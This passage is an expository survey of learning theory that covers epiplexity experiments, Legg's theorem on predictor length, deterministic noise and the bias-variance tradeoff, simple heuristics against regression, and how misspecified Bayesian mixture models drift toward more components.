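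The loss for rule 15 levelled off quickly, and the loss for rule 30 did not fall at all. For rule 54, it kept falling as the researchers used more computing time. Yet all three laws are equally short, and their data took equally long to generate. The amount of structure that a limited learner can use therefore depends on more than the length of the law. It also depends on how far ahead the learner must predict, because in another experiment the networks learned to predict four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells perfectly.

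Another experiment tested whether the extra length is a substitute for computing time. Networks had to predict the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps. One group predicted it directly. The other group, the "looped" networks, had to produce 16 rows in sequence, each four steps after the last, which makes it easier to apply the law itself. With little computing time, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as they received more time. Above a threshold of computing time, the looped networks gave the shorter one, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

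The researchers think the curves probably show that the direct networks learned more and more of the patterns that move along the row, and what happens when they collide, until a network had enough compute to simulate the law and no longer needed those patterns. The number of loops also mattered, as networks that produced only two, four or eight rows had no advantage over the direct ones.

If the explanation is right, the additional bits in the direct networks were useful to a learner with that time limit, but a learner with more time would not need them. Finzi and colleagues expect such a collapse to be rare with natural data, where more computing time should usually reveal more structure. They suggest that simulating basic physics might in principle replace a long model of natural data, but probably no physical observer could do the required computing.

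### When predicting takes more than generating

A learner with little computing time may need a model longer than the law itself, even if the law is quick to run. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then write the clues, but a reader has to infer the culprit from the clues. Similarly, a program that generates data may start from hidden facts that a predictor must infer.

Finzi and colleagues tested this with four steps of rule 30 on 32 random cells. They hid the first h cells of the starting row, with h from 0 to 5, and trained a network to predict the final row. The loss converged to h bits, the least possible when h random bits are missing. The computing time needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, which fits a strategy of trying all 2^h possible starting rows and discarding those that contradict the symbols seen so far. Epiplexity also rose, although the only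 change to the generating program was an added instruction to hide some cells.

In an easier version, a Markov chain with eight symbols generated sequences 512 symbols long. The network was given a table of the chain's transition probabilities, with the entries for h of the symbols missing. If the table is complete, the network only has to look up the probabilities, and if it is empty, the network has to estimate them all from the sequence so far. With a partial table it needs both methods, and the measured epiplexity was highest in this case. The final losses matched the theoretical optimum for a learner that combines the two methods, even though the program that generated the data never estimates probabilities.

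The order of the data can have the same effect. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final position. Calculating the final position from the moves is simple, but recovering the moves from the position is harder. With enough computing time, the position-first order left more unpredictable bits and produced higher epiplexity. After further training, the position-first networks were clearly better than the others at judging which side stood better in a position, and about equally good at chess puzzles. So at least some of the extra epiplexity was useful beyond the original task.

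Finzi and colleagues think it likely, but have not proved, that P* can be longer than the generating program by an arbitrarily large amount, even if P* may use more time than that program. Assuming one-way functions exist, they prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. Such a source prints a random string followed by a version of it scrambled with a fixed secret key. A counting argument shows that for some keys, no very short program predicts nearly as well as one that stores the key. But the key is part of the law here, so the result does not show that a learner ever needs a program longer than the law.

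### How reliable are the estimates?

The area under the loss curve gives only a rough estimate. It is the difference between two upper bounds, so it need not be an upper bound itself, and a program of that length might not run within the time limit. It is typically several times larger than the estimate from requential coding. The two methods mostly give the same ranking of similar data sets by how much structure they contain, but Finzi and colleagues warn that this need not hold in general. They recommend the area for crude comparisons because requential coding is typically two to ten times slower.

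Both methods consider only certain networks trained in certain ways, so they can miss a shorter hypothesis of another kind. The researchers expect such errors to be too small to reverse a large difference between data sets. That seems reasonable for rules 15 and 54, but the looped networks show that an estimate can fall abruptly when a different kind of solution becomes available. A flat loss curve is also ambiguous, because it could mean that no fast learner can find any structure or only that this network failed to. Under the usual assumption, there is a proof that no fast learner can find structure in the output of pseudorandom generators, but the curve is the only evidence that the same holds for 48 steps of rule 30.

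Almost all the experiments used each piece of training data once, so they provide little evidence about learners that train on the same data many times. For those learners, the loss on training data and the loss on new data can diverge.

For natural data, the estimates suggest that noise makes up most of the total. In a collection of small images, more than 99% of the information was random for networks of up to 160 million parameters, most of it in the exact values of pixels. Text had the highest epiplexity of the data tested, but there too it was a small fraction of the whole. For larger data sets, Finzi and colleagues derive a formula from published measurements of how loss falls with more data and larger networks. With unlimited computing time, the epiplexity of a data set of D tokens approaches

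β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. With their values for text, a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of structure, roughly 3% of the total. This rests on the simpler estimate, so the true figure may be several times lower. Ten times as much text would contain about five times as much structure. The best hypothesis keeps growing with the data, as an exact program for the noisy pattern does, but here the growth reduces the loss on new data.

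### Legg's theorem

For one kind of learner, it is possible to prove that no shorter hypothesis would do, which a loss curve cannot show. In 2006 Shane Legg considered *predictors*, programs that take any finite string of bits and always return a guess at the next bit. A predictor learns an infinite sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity at most n must be at least n − c bits long, where c is a constant independent of n.

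This is because, for any predictor p, we can build an infinite sequence that p gets wrong at every step. Each bit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the bits before it. A program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of p and a short loop, so the complexity of the sequence is at most the length of p plus c. If p were shorter than n − c bits, the sequence would be among those that p was supposed to learn.

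A predictor only slightly longer than n bits can eventually predict any infinite sequence printed by a program of up to n bits. Of all programs of up to n bits, some number h print an infinite sequence. The predictor stores h, in about n bits, and n, in about log n bits. To predict the symbol after the first k, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed at least k + 1 symbols. It then predicts symbol k + 1 of the first one, in a fixed order, that agrees with the data. Programs that contradict the data or print only finitely many symbols eventually drop out, and after that every prediction is correct. However, no algorithm can compute h for every n, and the wait for h programs to print enough symbols can be enormous.

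The theorem concerns the length of a whole learning method that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A single complex sequence may still be easy to learn. For example, a million coin tosses followed by zeros forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it, because it makes no mistakes after the tosses end. Nearly all of the sequence's complexity is noise from the tosses, which the predictor doesn't need to store.

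The same construction works with a time limit. The list contains all predictors of up to a million bits, and any late answer counts as a guess of 0. The sequence contradicts each predictor in turn and returns to the top after reaching the end, so every predictor on the list makes infinitely many mistakes. The program that prints the sequence needs only the number one million, the time limit and a loop, which might take a few hundred bits. Any predictor that learns the sequence within the time limit, if one exists, must be longer than a million bits, but a slightly slower predictor could run the short program. These mistakes may be extremely rare, however, because the list has up to about 2^1,000,001 entries and the sequence contradicts only one at a time.

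### Later work on epiplexity

Other researchers soon used epiplexity as a training goal. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) examines a fast approximation to it, which the paper credits to Zhang and Levin. The approximation fits a simple predictor to an image network's output and gives a higher score if the predictor's weights spread evenly over many directions. The paper proves that two networks can have the same score even though one network's output allows perfect classification of the images and the other's allows only guessing.

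Their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also show that a network's output can be easier to predict but less useful for classification. Showing the simple predictor partly masked images instead of whole ones raised classification accuracy from 3.19% to 7.02%. A different training goal made the network's output much easier to predict, reducing error on new images by 83.51%, compared with 18.56% for the masked version, but its accuracy was only 3.30%. These are early results from two runs of each method, and they concern the approximation rather than epiplexity itself. They are consistent with Finzi and colleagues' warning that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether a particular task needs it.

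*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) addresses this problem in a theory of financial markets by measuring structure relative to a chosen target, such as next month's returns. The measure is the number of bits a model saves over a benchmark in predicting that target, minus the length of the model. In one of the paper's examples, a simulator of financial crises, a model that sees only the simulated prices may have to learn about intermediate mechanisms such as forced selling and vanishing liquidity. If the model also receives the simulator's code and has time to run it, it may need almost none of that structure.

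## What it costs to fit detail that the model cannot represent

A learner can have all the computing time it wants and still miss the law behind its data, because its set of hypotheses does not contain that law. Suppose the learner wants to predict a number y from a number x. A hypothesis is then a curve h(x), which becomes a probability distribution over y once we add normally distributed errors around it. Let f be the true curve (the *target*) and h* the curve in the learner's set with the smallest average squared distance from f. The deterministic noise at x is

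f(x) − h*(x).

In *Overfitting*, a lecture from a Caltech machine-learning course, Abu-Mostafa (2012) names two ways deterministic noise differs from random noise. It depends on the hypothesis set, so a learner with a richer set has less of it. It is also fixed for a given x. If the learner measures y a hundred times at the same x, the random errors largely average out, but the gap between f and h* stays the same.

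Lin's *Hazard of Overfitting* gives an extreme example in which the target is sin(1126x) for x between 0 and 2π and the hypotheses are straight lines through the origin. The target goes up and down 1,126 times, so the best line, h*, is practically flat and almost the whole target is deterministic noise. Lin compares this noise to the output of a pseudorandom generator. The comparison works for a learner that sees each x only once, because one measurement doesn't show how much of its distance from h* would recur if the same x were measured again. But a learner can eliminate this noise by adding sine waves to its hypothesis set, whereas no fast learner can predict the output of a good generator.

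### Bias, variance and random noise

If the learner always found h*, deterministic noise would cost it only the gap between h* and f. With limited data it finds some other curve g, which changes from sample to sample. Let ḡ be the average of these curves over all samples of a given size, and let a new observation be y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error at x is then

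E[(g(x) − y)²] = E[(g(x) − ḡ(x))²] + (ḡ(x) − f(x))² + σ².

The first term is the *variance*, which measures how much the fitted curve depends on the particular sample. The second is the square of the *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over samples. The third is the random noise in the new observation, which no hypothesis can remove. The formula comes from writing g − y as (g − ḡ) + (ḡ − f) − ε and squaring. The cross terms vanish because g − ḡ averages to zero over samples and the new ε is independent of the old data.

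Abu-Mostafa equates the squared bias with deterministic noise, which is an approximation because the average curve ḡ need not equal h*. Deterministic noise can also raise the variance, because the learner bends its curve to match the unrepresented part of the target wherever it happens to have data.

A model that cannot represent the truth may predict better than one that can. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Higher-degree polynomials always fitted the sample better, but those of degree 4 predicted new observations best. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve was a cubic. Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 were biased there and those of degree 3 or more were not, but variance rose with degree. A quadratic predicted better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10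 polynomial could match the cubic exactly.

### The price of a parameter

For *least squares*, the method that picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the sample, we can calculate the variance. Each coefficient multiplies a *feature*, such as 1, x or x². Let z be the list of p features at a new point, and Z a table with one row of features for each of the n observations. *An analytic learning setup*, an appendix to a Caltech thesis, shows that random noise contributes a variance of

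σ² · zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z.

With many observations, ZᵀZ is close to n times the average of zzᵀ. The expression after σ² then averages p/n over new points, so

variance ≈ (p/n) · σ².

This extra error raises the KL divergence by about p/(2n) nats, or 0.72p/n bits, for each new observation. With 100 training observations, each unneeded coefficient therefore adds about 0.007 bits per prediction, whatever the noise level.

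The approximation fails when p is not small compared with n. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) derives an exact formula for independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. If U is the variance of the part of the target that the chosen features leave out, the expected squared error on a new observation is

(U + σ²) · (1 + p/(n − p − 1)), for p up to n − 2.

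With 100 observations and 50 coefficients, the fraction is about 1.02, about twice the 0.5 that p/n suggests. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) gives the large-sample limit of the error as σ²/(1 − p/n) when the features leave nothing out. This limit grows without bound as p approaches n. When p is well above n, the error can fall again, and large networks can fit noise without much harm.

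The exact formula depends on U and σ² only through their sum, so unrepresented structure adds as much error here as random noise of the same variance. It adds error both because it is missing from the learner's prediction and because it distorts the coefficients. This equivalence depends on the features being independent. *An analytic learning setup* gives a more general formula, in which the unrepresented part has its own term. That term compares the part's value at the new point with what the learner would predict there after fitting that part in the sample. If the features are correlated, the ones in the model can partly stand in for those outside it.

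The exact formula also tells us when it is worth adding a real feature. If the feature accounts for an amount a of the target's variance, adding it lowers the expected error only if

a > (U + σ²)/(n − p − 1),

where U and p are the values before the addition. Suppose 50 equally important features determine the target completely, each accounting for 2% of its variance, and there is no random noise at all. The expected errors are:

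| Features used | 30 observations | 51 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With 30 observations, the learner does best to ignore all the features and always predict zero, even though every feature affects the target and the target is deterministic. At 51 observations, adding a feature removes exactly as much error as it introduces. With more observations, each added feature improves the learner's predictions.

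### A noisy target and a noiseless one

The same thing happens with curves. In an experiment from *Learning From Data*, the textbook that Abu-Mostafa wrote with Malik Magdon-Ismail and Lin, one target is a 10th-order polynomial with random noise added to the data. The other is a 50th-order polynomial without any noise. The learner fits both a 2nd-order and a 10th-order polynomial to a small sample from each target, with these squared errors:

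| Target | Fitted curve | Error on the sample | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th order, noisy | 2nd order | 0.050 | 0.127 |
| 10th order, noisy | 10th order | 0.034 | 9.00 |
| 50th order, noiseless | 2nd order | 0.029 | 0.120 |
| 50th order, noiseless | 10th order | 0.00001 | 7,680 |

On the noisy target, the 10th-order fit has about a third less sample error than the 2nd-order fit, but its error on new points is 71 times as large. Abu-Mostafa describes two learners who both know that the target is of 10th order. One fits a 10th-order curve, while the other fits a 2nd-order curve and predicts far better. When data are scarce, knowing the target's form is therefore not reason enough to fit that form. With enough data, the first learner would predict better, because 10th-order curves include the target and the second learner's bias would remain.

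The noiseless case is more surprising, because the 10th-order fit passes almost exactly through the data, yet its squared error on new points is 64,000 times that of the 2nd-order fit. Its squared error of 7,680 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 88, on a target that varies by only about two units. The size of this error may not be typical, since it comes from a single sample and one wild swing of the curve can dominate the average.

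The simpler curve wins because of deterministic noise combined with a small sample. The best 10th-order curve is at least as close to the target as the best 2nd-order one, since every 2nd-order polynomial is also a 10th-order polynomial with some coefficients set to zero. But a small sample doesn't identify that best 10th-order curve. The learner adjusts eleven coefficients to match the 50th-order target at the sampled points, even where the target's values there come from bends that no 10th-order curve can follow between the points. A 2nd-order curve has only three coefficients, so it can't match most of those bends, and they remain in the sample error.

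With 15 observations, the formula for independent features multiplies the unrepresented variance by 1.27 for three coefficients and by 4.67 for eleven. Polynomials can do much worse, because coefficients that fit a few points closely may produce enormous values between those points or near the ends of the interval.

A larger version of the experiment used random polynomials, scaled to a common size, as targets. It measured overfitting as the error of the 10th-order fit on new points minus that of the 2nd-order fit. One series used 20th-order targets and varied the variance of the random noise from 0 to 2. The other kept the noise variance at 0.1 and varied the order of the target up to 100. Both series used samples of roughly 80 to 120 points.

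Overfitting increased with random noise and target complexity, and decreased with the number of observations. The two series produced broadly similar patterns, which supports treating structure the model cannot represent as a kind of noise. But the second series always included some random noise, so the evidence that overfitting can occur without it comes from the noiseless 50th-order target and the formula above.

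### Memory that irrelevant detail takes up

Variance arises because the learner has too little data for each coefficient. A learner with limited memory would have a second problem even if it estimated every coefficient perfectly, because the memory it uses for irrelevant detail is not available for regularities that matter.

For example, a 70-bit memory can hold the 65-bit distribution describing the noisy pattern and its flip rate. If the learner uses 14 bits to record three past flips, only 56 bits remain, which is too few for the distribution. It then has to predict with a fair coin, which adds 0.531 bits per symbol to its loss, or 531 bits over the next 1,000 symbols. In a mixture with unlimited memory, the same stored flips would cancel out and do no harm, so whether excess length harms prediction depends partly on how much memory the learner has.

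Real but weak regularities can crowd out strong ones in the same way. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) contrasts models that use randomly selected features with "prescient" models that add the most useful features first. Suppose that one strong feature accounts for half of a target's variance, 50 weak ones account for 1% each, and there is no random noise. A learner that fits five features to 100 observations has an expected error of 0.48 if it uses the strong feature and four weak ones. If it uses five weak features, the error is 1.00, no better than always predicting zero. Both models have five coefficients, so the difference comes entirely from the features left out. A random choice of five features would miss the strong one about nine times in ten.

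A bounded learner should therefore prefer regularities that reduce prediction error the most for the memory they use, but it has to judge this from the sample. Fleuret's *Over and under fitting* describes a learner that classifies each point on a plane by a majority vote among its 51 nearest neighbours in the training data. The vote smooths away random errors when the true pattern is a single large disk, but if the pattern also includes a small disk, the vote erases it completely. A learner that doesn't know the true outline could mistake the few points in the small disk for random noise, so a rule strict enough to exclude noise may also exclude a real regularity.

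### Simple rules against flexible methods

People constantly learn from small samples, and their memory is limited. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that simple rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, suit these conditions and can predict better than methods that use more information, even when gathering and processing that information takes no effort.

One of their main examples is *take-the-best*, a rule for judging which of two objects scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The learner has yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. It ranks the cues by how often each gives the right answer when it distinguishes two objects. It then judges the pair by the first cue on the list that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. Another rule, *tallying*, counts the cues in favour of each object and gives them all equal weight. Multiple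 regression, by contrast, estimates a separate weight for every cue and accounts for correlations among the cues.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the three methods in 1999 on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Regression fitted the known cases best, but on average both heuristics predicted new cases more accurately. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

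In the task of comparing cities, take-the-best also predicted better than a nearest-neighbour method, a simple neural network and two methods that build decision trees, at every sample size tested. In an earlier comparison, the flexible methods had done better than take-the-best on large samples, but they were tested partly on the data they had learned from. The cues in this task were correlated (from −0.25 to 0.54), and the other methods tried to estimate those dependencies. When the researchers changed take-the-best to account for them too, its accuracy fell to about the same level as theirs.

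This agrees with the calculation for the 50 weak features. Estimating the real dependencies between the cues from few observations increased variance more than it reduced bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that almost all the rival methods can represent any pattern of answers that take-the-best can produce, so its advantage must come from lower variance. Earlier research found that tallying succeeds when the cues predict the outcome only moderately well, they correlate with one another, and there is at least one cue for every ten objects. In the least-squares approximation, fitting one coefficient per ten observations adds a tenth of the noise variance to the error.

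Investment is another case in which many parameters must be estimated from little data. One study compared 14 optimising methods, each given ten years of stock data, with a rule that divides the money equally among the options and uses no past data. Across seven investment problems, none of the 14 earned consistently better returns than the equal split, although the equal split ranked only fifth on one measure of return relative to risk.

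But heuristics can fail even when they have no bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues in which take-the-best was unbiased but predicted worse than the version that accounts for dependencies, again because the two differed in variance. *AI biases as asymmetries* argues more generally that some biased ways of generalising are more accurate than unbiased ones, but that adding bias does not generally improve accuracy.

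### Is it better to ignore information or to give it less weight?

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, dispute that the heuristics succeed because they ignore information. Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

X contains the cues and y contains the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalises large weights. When θ = 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ corresponds to a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero.

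In their version, the learner knows in advance which direction each cue points. As the prior strengthens, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. A choice between two objects depends only on those ratios, so in the limit the method becomes tallying. A second model penalises only the influence of correlations between cues, and with a suitable decision rule its limit is take-the-best. Each heuristic is therefore at one end of a scale, with ordinary regression at the other.

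Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets from the original comparison. On every one, a prior of intermediate strength predicted better than either the heuristic or ordinary regression. They also found that the heuristic's advantage over regression depended on sample size. In data on house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

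These results undermine the strong claim that discarding information is better than using it. A learner with enough capacity should keep the weights and correlations but rely on them less when it has little data. The theoretical argument that more information always helps assumes a correctly specified Bayesian model, which a learner may not have when it models a system more complex than itself. The comparison on the 20 data sets is better evidence because it does not depend on that assumption.

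The analysis also leaves out limits on memory and computation. A learner that cannot store the correlations may be unable to use an intermediate model, and a heuristic could be the best it can do. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people use the heuristics or a more sophisticated method that the heuristics resemble.

Using less information does not always take less effort, so the number of cues a rule uses is a poor measure of the demands it makes on a bounded learner. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that people were slower with take-the-best than with tallying and did worse with it under time pressure, apparently because they had to direct attention to the right cue. The result reversed when a different format made that cue easier to find.

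### Do people prefer simpler explanations?

The success of simple rules on data sets doesn't show that people favour simplicity. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured that preference directly in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, a preprint that eLife has published with reviews. Participants saw two shapes and ten dots scattered around a hidden point on one of them, and had to say which shape contained the point. In one version, the shapes were a spot and a line. The line is the more flexible explanation because the hidden point could be anywhere along it.

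When the dots lie equally far from both shapes, an ideal Bayesian observer chooses the spot over the line, because it averages over all positions on the line and most of them would make the observed dots improbable. Other versions of the task tested whether people also penalise a shape for being longer, for having an end near the dots, or for curving away from them. A shape that curves around the dots has more of its points close to them, so the ideal observer favours it over one that curves away. The researchers scaled each preference so that 0 means judging by distance alone and 1 means penalising as much as the ideal observer does.

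| Feature penalised | Asked which shape produced the dots | Asked which shape was closest |
|---|---|---|
| More dimensions (line against spot) | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Position of the shape's ends | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Greater length | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Curving away from the dots | 2.21 | 2.27 |

The first column of results comes from 202 people in four groups of about 50. On average they penalised all four features, though the evidence was weaker for length than for the others. Their penalties were often far from ideal. For example, they were more than four times too strong for an extra dimension and about four times too weak for length. Individuals varied widely, and those further from the ideal tended to make more mistakes, especially in the versions with the line and the curves.

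For the second column, the researchers asked 201 other people only which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. A preference for simplicity can only reduce accuracy on that question, yet these people showed much the same pattern of preferences. Neural networks trained on the closest-shape question showed almost no preference for simplicity, while networks trained on the original question learned penalties close to the ideal. The researchers conclude that the human preference is not just learned for a particular task.

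eLife's assessment of *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making* calls the approach important and the evidence convincing. The version of December 2025 is the original preprint, which the researchers had not yet revised in response to the reviews. The tasks were also much simpler than most things people try to explain. A strong preference for simplicity had little effect on the score, as the ideal observer would beat one that judged by distance alone on only about five of 500 trials.

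The hidden point always lay on one of the two shapes, so the participants' hypotheses included the true source and all the noise was random. The experiments therefore measure how people guard against random noise, but not how they respond when every explanation they can consider is wrong.

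## How the posterior moves to longer hypotheses when the true one is missing

When the true source is among the hypotheses, as in the experiments with shapes and dots, a learner that penalises length won't prefer a longer hypothesis to the true one once it has enough data, because the longer one fits no better in the long run. When the true source is missing, a longer hypothesis may fit each new observation slightly better on average. Its advantage then grows in proportion to the data, while the penalty grows much more slowly or not at all.

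### What an extra component costs

Scientists often describe data as coming from several groups, such as the cell types in a piece of tissue. A *finite mixture model* gives each group its own distribution, called a *component*, and adds them together:

f(x) = p₁ψ(x; θ₁) + p₂ψ(x; θ₂) + … + p_kψ(x; θ_k)

Here p₁ is the share of the data that comes from the first component, and θ₁ is that component's parameters. If each component is a normal distribution over a single measurement, an extra component adds three parameters: a mean, a variance and a share. Each hypothesis averages over its own components, whereas mixture prediction averages over many hypotheses.

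Suppose the data come from a single group with a slightly lopsided distribution. A single normal component is symmetrical, so it can't match that distribution, but a mixture of two overlapping components can be lopsided too and fit more closely. Let δ be the resulting fall in KL divergence, in nats per observation. After n observations, the log-likelihood of the two-component model is higher by about nδ.

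The extra parameters also have a cost, because the posterior probability of a model depends on its average fit over all the parameter values that the prior allows. The data narrow each parameter down to a range whose width shrinks like 1/√n. Only about that share of the prior's range fits well, which costs ln √n, or ½ ln n, per parameter. With d extra parameters, the longer model becomes more probable when

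nδ > (d/2) ln n.

If δ is 0.001 nats and d is 3, the two sides are equal near 14,400 observations, ignoring constants. At 5,000 observations, the odds are about 2,400 to one in favour of the single component. At 28,800, they are about 660,000 to one in favour of two components. The learner is then almost certain of the longer hypothesis, although that hypothesis improves each prediction by only 0.001 nats.

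| Gain per observation | Crossover with three extra parameters |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | about 1,040 observations |
| 0.001 nats | about 14,400 observations |
| 0.0001 nats | about 182,000 observations |

A stricter prior only delays the crossover. An extra 20-bit penalty on the longer model moves the crossover for δ = 0.001 from about 14,400 to about 29,300 observations. After the second component, a third can remove part of the remaining error, usually with a smaller δ and therefore a later crossover. If no finite number of normal components reproduces the lopsided shape exactly, a longer hypothesis can always reduce the error further.

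If the true source is a single normal distribution, δ is zero, and an extra component can improve the fit only by matching noise in the sample. For most families of models, d unneeded parameters improve the total fit by about d/2 nats, regardless of sample size. The penalty of (d/2) ln n soon exceeds this gain as n grows.

### Why no finite number of components is enough

*Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that this growth has no limit when the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong. For a learner with a prior over every possible number of components, the posterior probability of exactly k components then tends to zero for every finite k as the data accumulate. Nobile had shown in 1994 that the posterior of such a learner settles on the true number if the shape is exactly right.

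The theorem has these conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from a distribution that is not a finite mixture of the learner's components.
- Such mixtures can nevertheless come as close to the true distribution as one likes. For every ε > 0, the prior gives some probability to mixtures within a KL divergence of ε.
- Small changes in a component's parameters make only small changes in its distribution.
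- Two different sets of components and shares never produce the same mixture. Otherwise the number of components would have no definite meaning.
- If a component's parameters run off towards extreme values, the component becomes either ever flatter or ever more sharply peaked.

Normal components with unknown means and variances meet the last three conditions, in any number of dimensions.

The proof starts from Schwartz's 1965 theorem that the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the true one. Cai and colleagues then show that, for any k, some region around the true distribution contains no mixture of k or fewer components.

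To see why, suppose that mixtures of at most k components could come arbitrarily close to the true distribution. If their parameters stay bounded, some sequence of these mixtures has parameters that converge, and its limit is a mixture of at most k components that equals the true distribution. This contradicts the first condition. If instead a component's parameters become ever more extreme while its weight does not shrink to zero, that component spreads out without limit or collapses to a spike. The true distribution does neither, so the mixtures cannot be approaching it. As the posterior concentrates on the true distribution, the probability it assigns to any fixed number of components must therefore fall to zero.

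This argument gives no rate, so it doesn't show whether the shift to longer hypotheses matters for a learner with 1,000 observations. The crossover calculation is a better but still rough guide.

Capping the number of components doesn't solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically settles on whatever cap the learner chose. A more elaborate component shape doesn't help unless it is exactly right. They leave open what happens when each component is itself a flexible mixture, and whether robust methods such as coarsened posteriors would help.

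### From 50 observations to 10,000

Cai and colleagues also simulated the effect. They generated data from one or two groups and fitted mixtures of normal components to samples of 50, 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 observations. Their prior penalised additional components only slightly, multiplying the prior probability by 0.9 for each one. The posterior settled on the correct number of components when the groups were normal. It moved to higher numbers as the sample grew when the groups followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution.

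For data from a single Laplace group, the best single normal component has an expected log-likelihood about 0.072 nats per observation below that of the true distribution. Extra components can recover at most that difference. If a second component recovers between half and all of it, the posterior should begin to favor two components at between about 95 and 225 observations, near the lower end of the sizes tested.

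In another simulation, 99% or 90% of the data came from two normal groups centred at 5 and 10, and the rest from a Laplace distribution centred at 0. The posterior again moved to higher numbers of components, even with only 1% contamination. But part of that increase is correct because the Laplace observations are a third group, and only components beyond the third compensate for a wrong shape.

The researchers also tested the model on gene-expression data, where the aim is often to count cell types. One data set covered about 3,000 cells from the mouse brain and the other 203 samples of human lung tissue. They fitted the model to small subsets, then to larger ones that included them. In the mouse data, the posterior matched the known number of groups at 100 cells, then shifted to higher numbers as they added more cells. In the lung data too, it matched the known number only for the smallest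 subsets.

This is dangerous because the posterior looks well concentrated at each sample size. Someone who had collected only 100 mouse cells would have found the right answer and had no reason to suspect that it depended on the sample size. However, these examples do not show that slight misspecification causes large errors. The model made the crude assumption that measurements of different genes were uncorrelated within each group, and Cai and colleagues chose it to illustrate the problem rather than to model cells carefully.

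### How much does the growth matter in practice?

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, examined how far such results affect samples of ordinary size. They generated 50 data sets, each with 10,000 two-dimensional points from four normal groups, one of which was tilted because its two coordinates were correlated. They then fitted normal components that could stretch along either axis but not tilt.

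The posterior typically concentrated on one number of groups, but that number differed between data sets. Researchers often report a single representative grouping instead of the whole posterior, and the most consistent method for choosing one gave seven groups in most cases. In one example, four untilted components together covered the tilted group, and the other three groups had one component each.

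Chaumeny and colleagues also reanalysed the mouse cells, using the ten genes whose measurements varied most. They compared a mixture that has a prior on the number of components with a *Dirichlet process mixture*, a popular alternative in which the expected number of components grows with the sample size. They scored how well the resulting clusters matched the seven known cell types, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

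| Components | Most probable number, prior on the number | Most probable number, Dirichlet process | Agreement with known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can tilt | 8 | 8 | 0.35–0.38 |
| Cannot tilt | 16 | 18 | 0.33–0.35 |

The restricted components doubled the number of groups but lowered the agreement only a little, apparently because the extra components mostly split groups found by the more flexible model and seldom mixed cells from different ones. The small difference is weak reassurance, since no version came close to recovering the known types. The number of groups reported also depended heavily on the method for choosing a representative grouping. With untilted components and a prior on their number, it ranged from 14 to 59.

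Chaumeny and colleagues conclude that misspecified mixtures can greatly overestimate the number of groups but often remain interpretable. They tested only components that were too restricted, not components from a different family, such as normal components fitted to Laplace groups.

Each component that the posterior adds after the crossover brings the predicted distribution slightly closer to the true one, so the extra length is useful for prediction. The error comes from treating the number of components as the number of real groups.

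### A regression in which extra length does harm

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which longer hypotheses make predictions worse. Their learner predicts y from x with a polynomial of degree 0 to 50 and assumes the errors around the curve have the same variance at every x. To generate each observation, the researchers toss a fair coin. On heads, they draw x at random between −1 and 1 and draw y from a normal distribution with mean zero. On tails, they set both to exactly 0.

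The true curve is therefore flat, and the learner's simplest model contains it. Only the assumption about the noise is wrong, because half of the points have no noise. The best distribution in the set has no slope terms, and its error variance is half that of the noisy points. It has the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest squared error, and it correctly predicts its own average squared error.

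The points at (0, 0) led the learner to overfit, even though they lie exactly on the curve it should find. After 50 observations, the most probable polynomial had a degree of about 50, the highest allowed. After 100, the average curve under the posterior still bent away from zero, although less wildly than the least-squares curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), the same learner predicted very well.

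The main experiment replaces the powers of x with up to 50 independent features. Four features have a true slope of 0.1 each, and the others have no effect. In half of the observations, every feature and y are again 0. The best possible squared error is 0.025. Until about 100 observations, the learner's average error over its predictions so far was about three times that, roughly 0.075. It would have done better by ignoring every feature and always predicting zero, which would have given an error of 0.045. The learner was also overconfident, as its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors.

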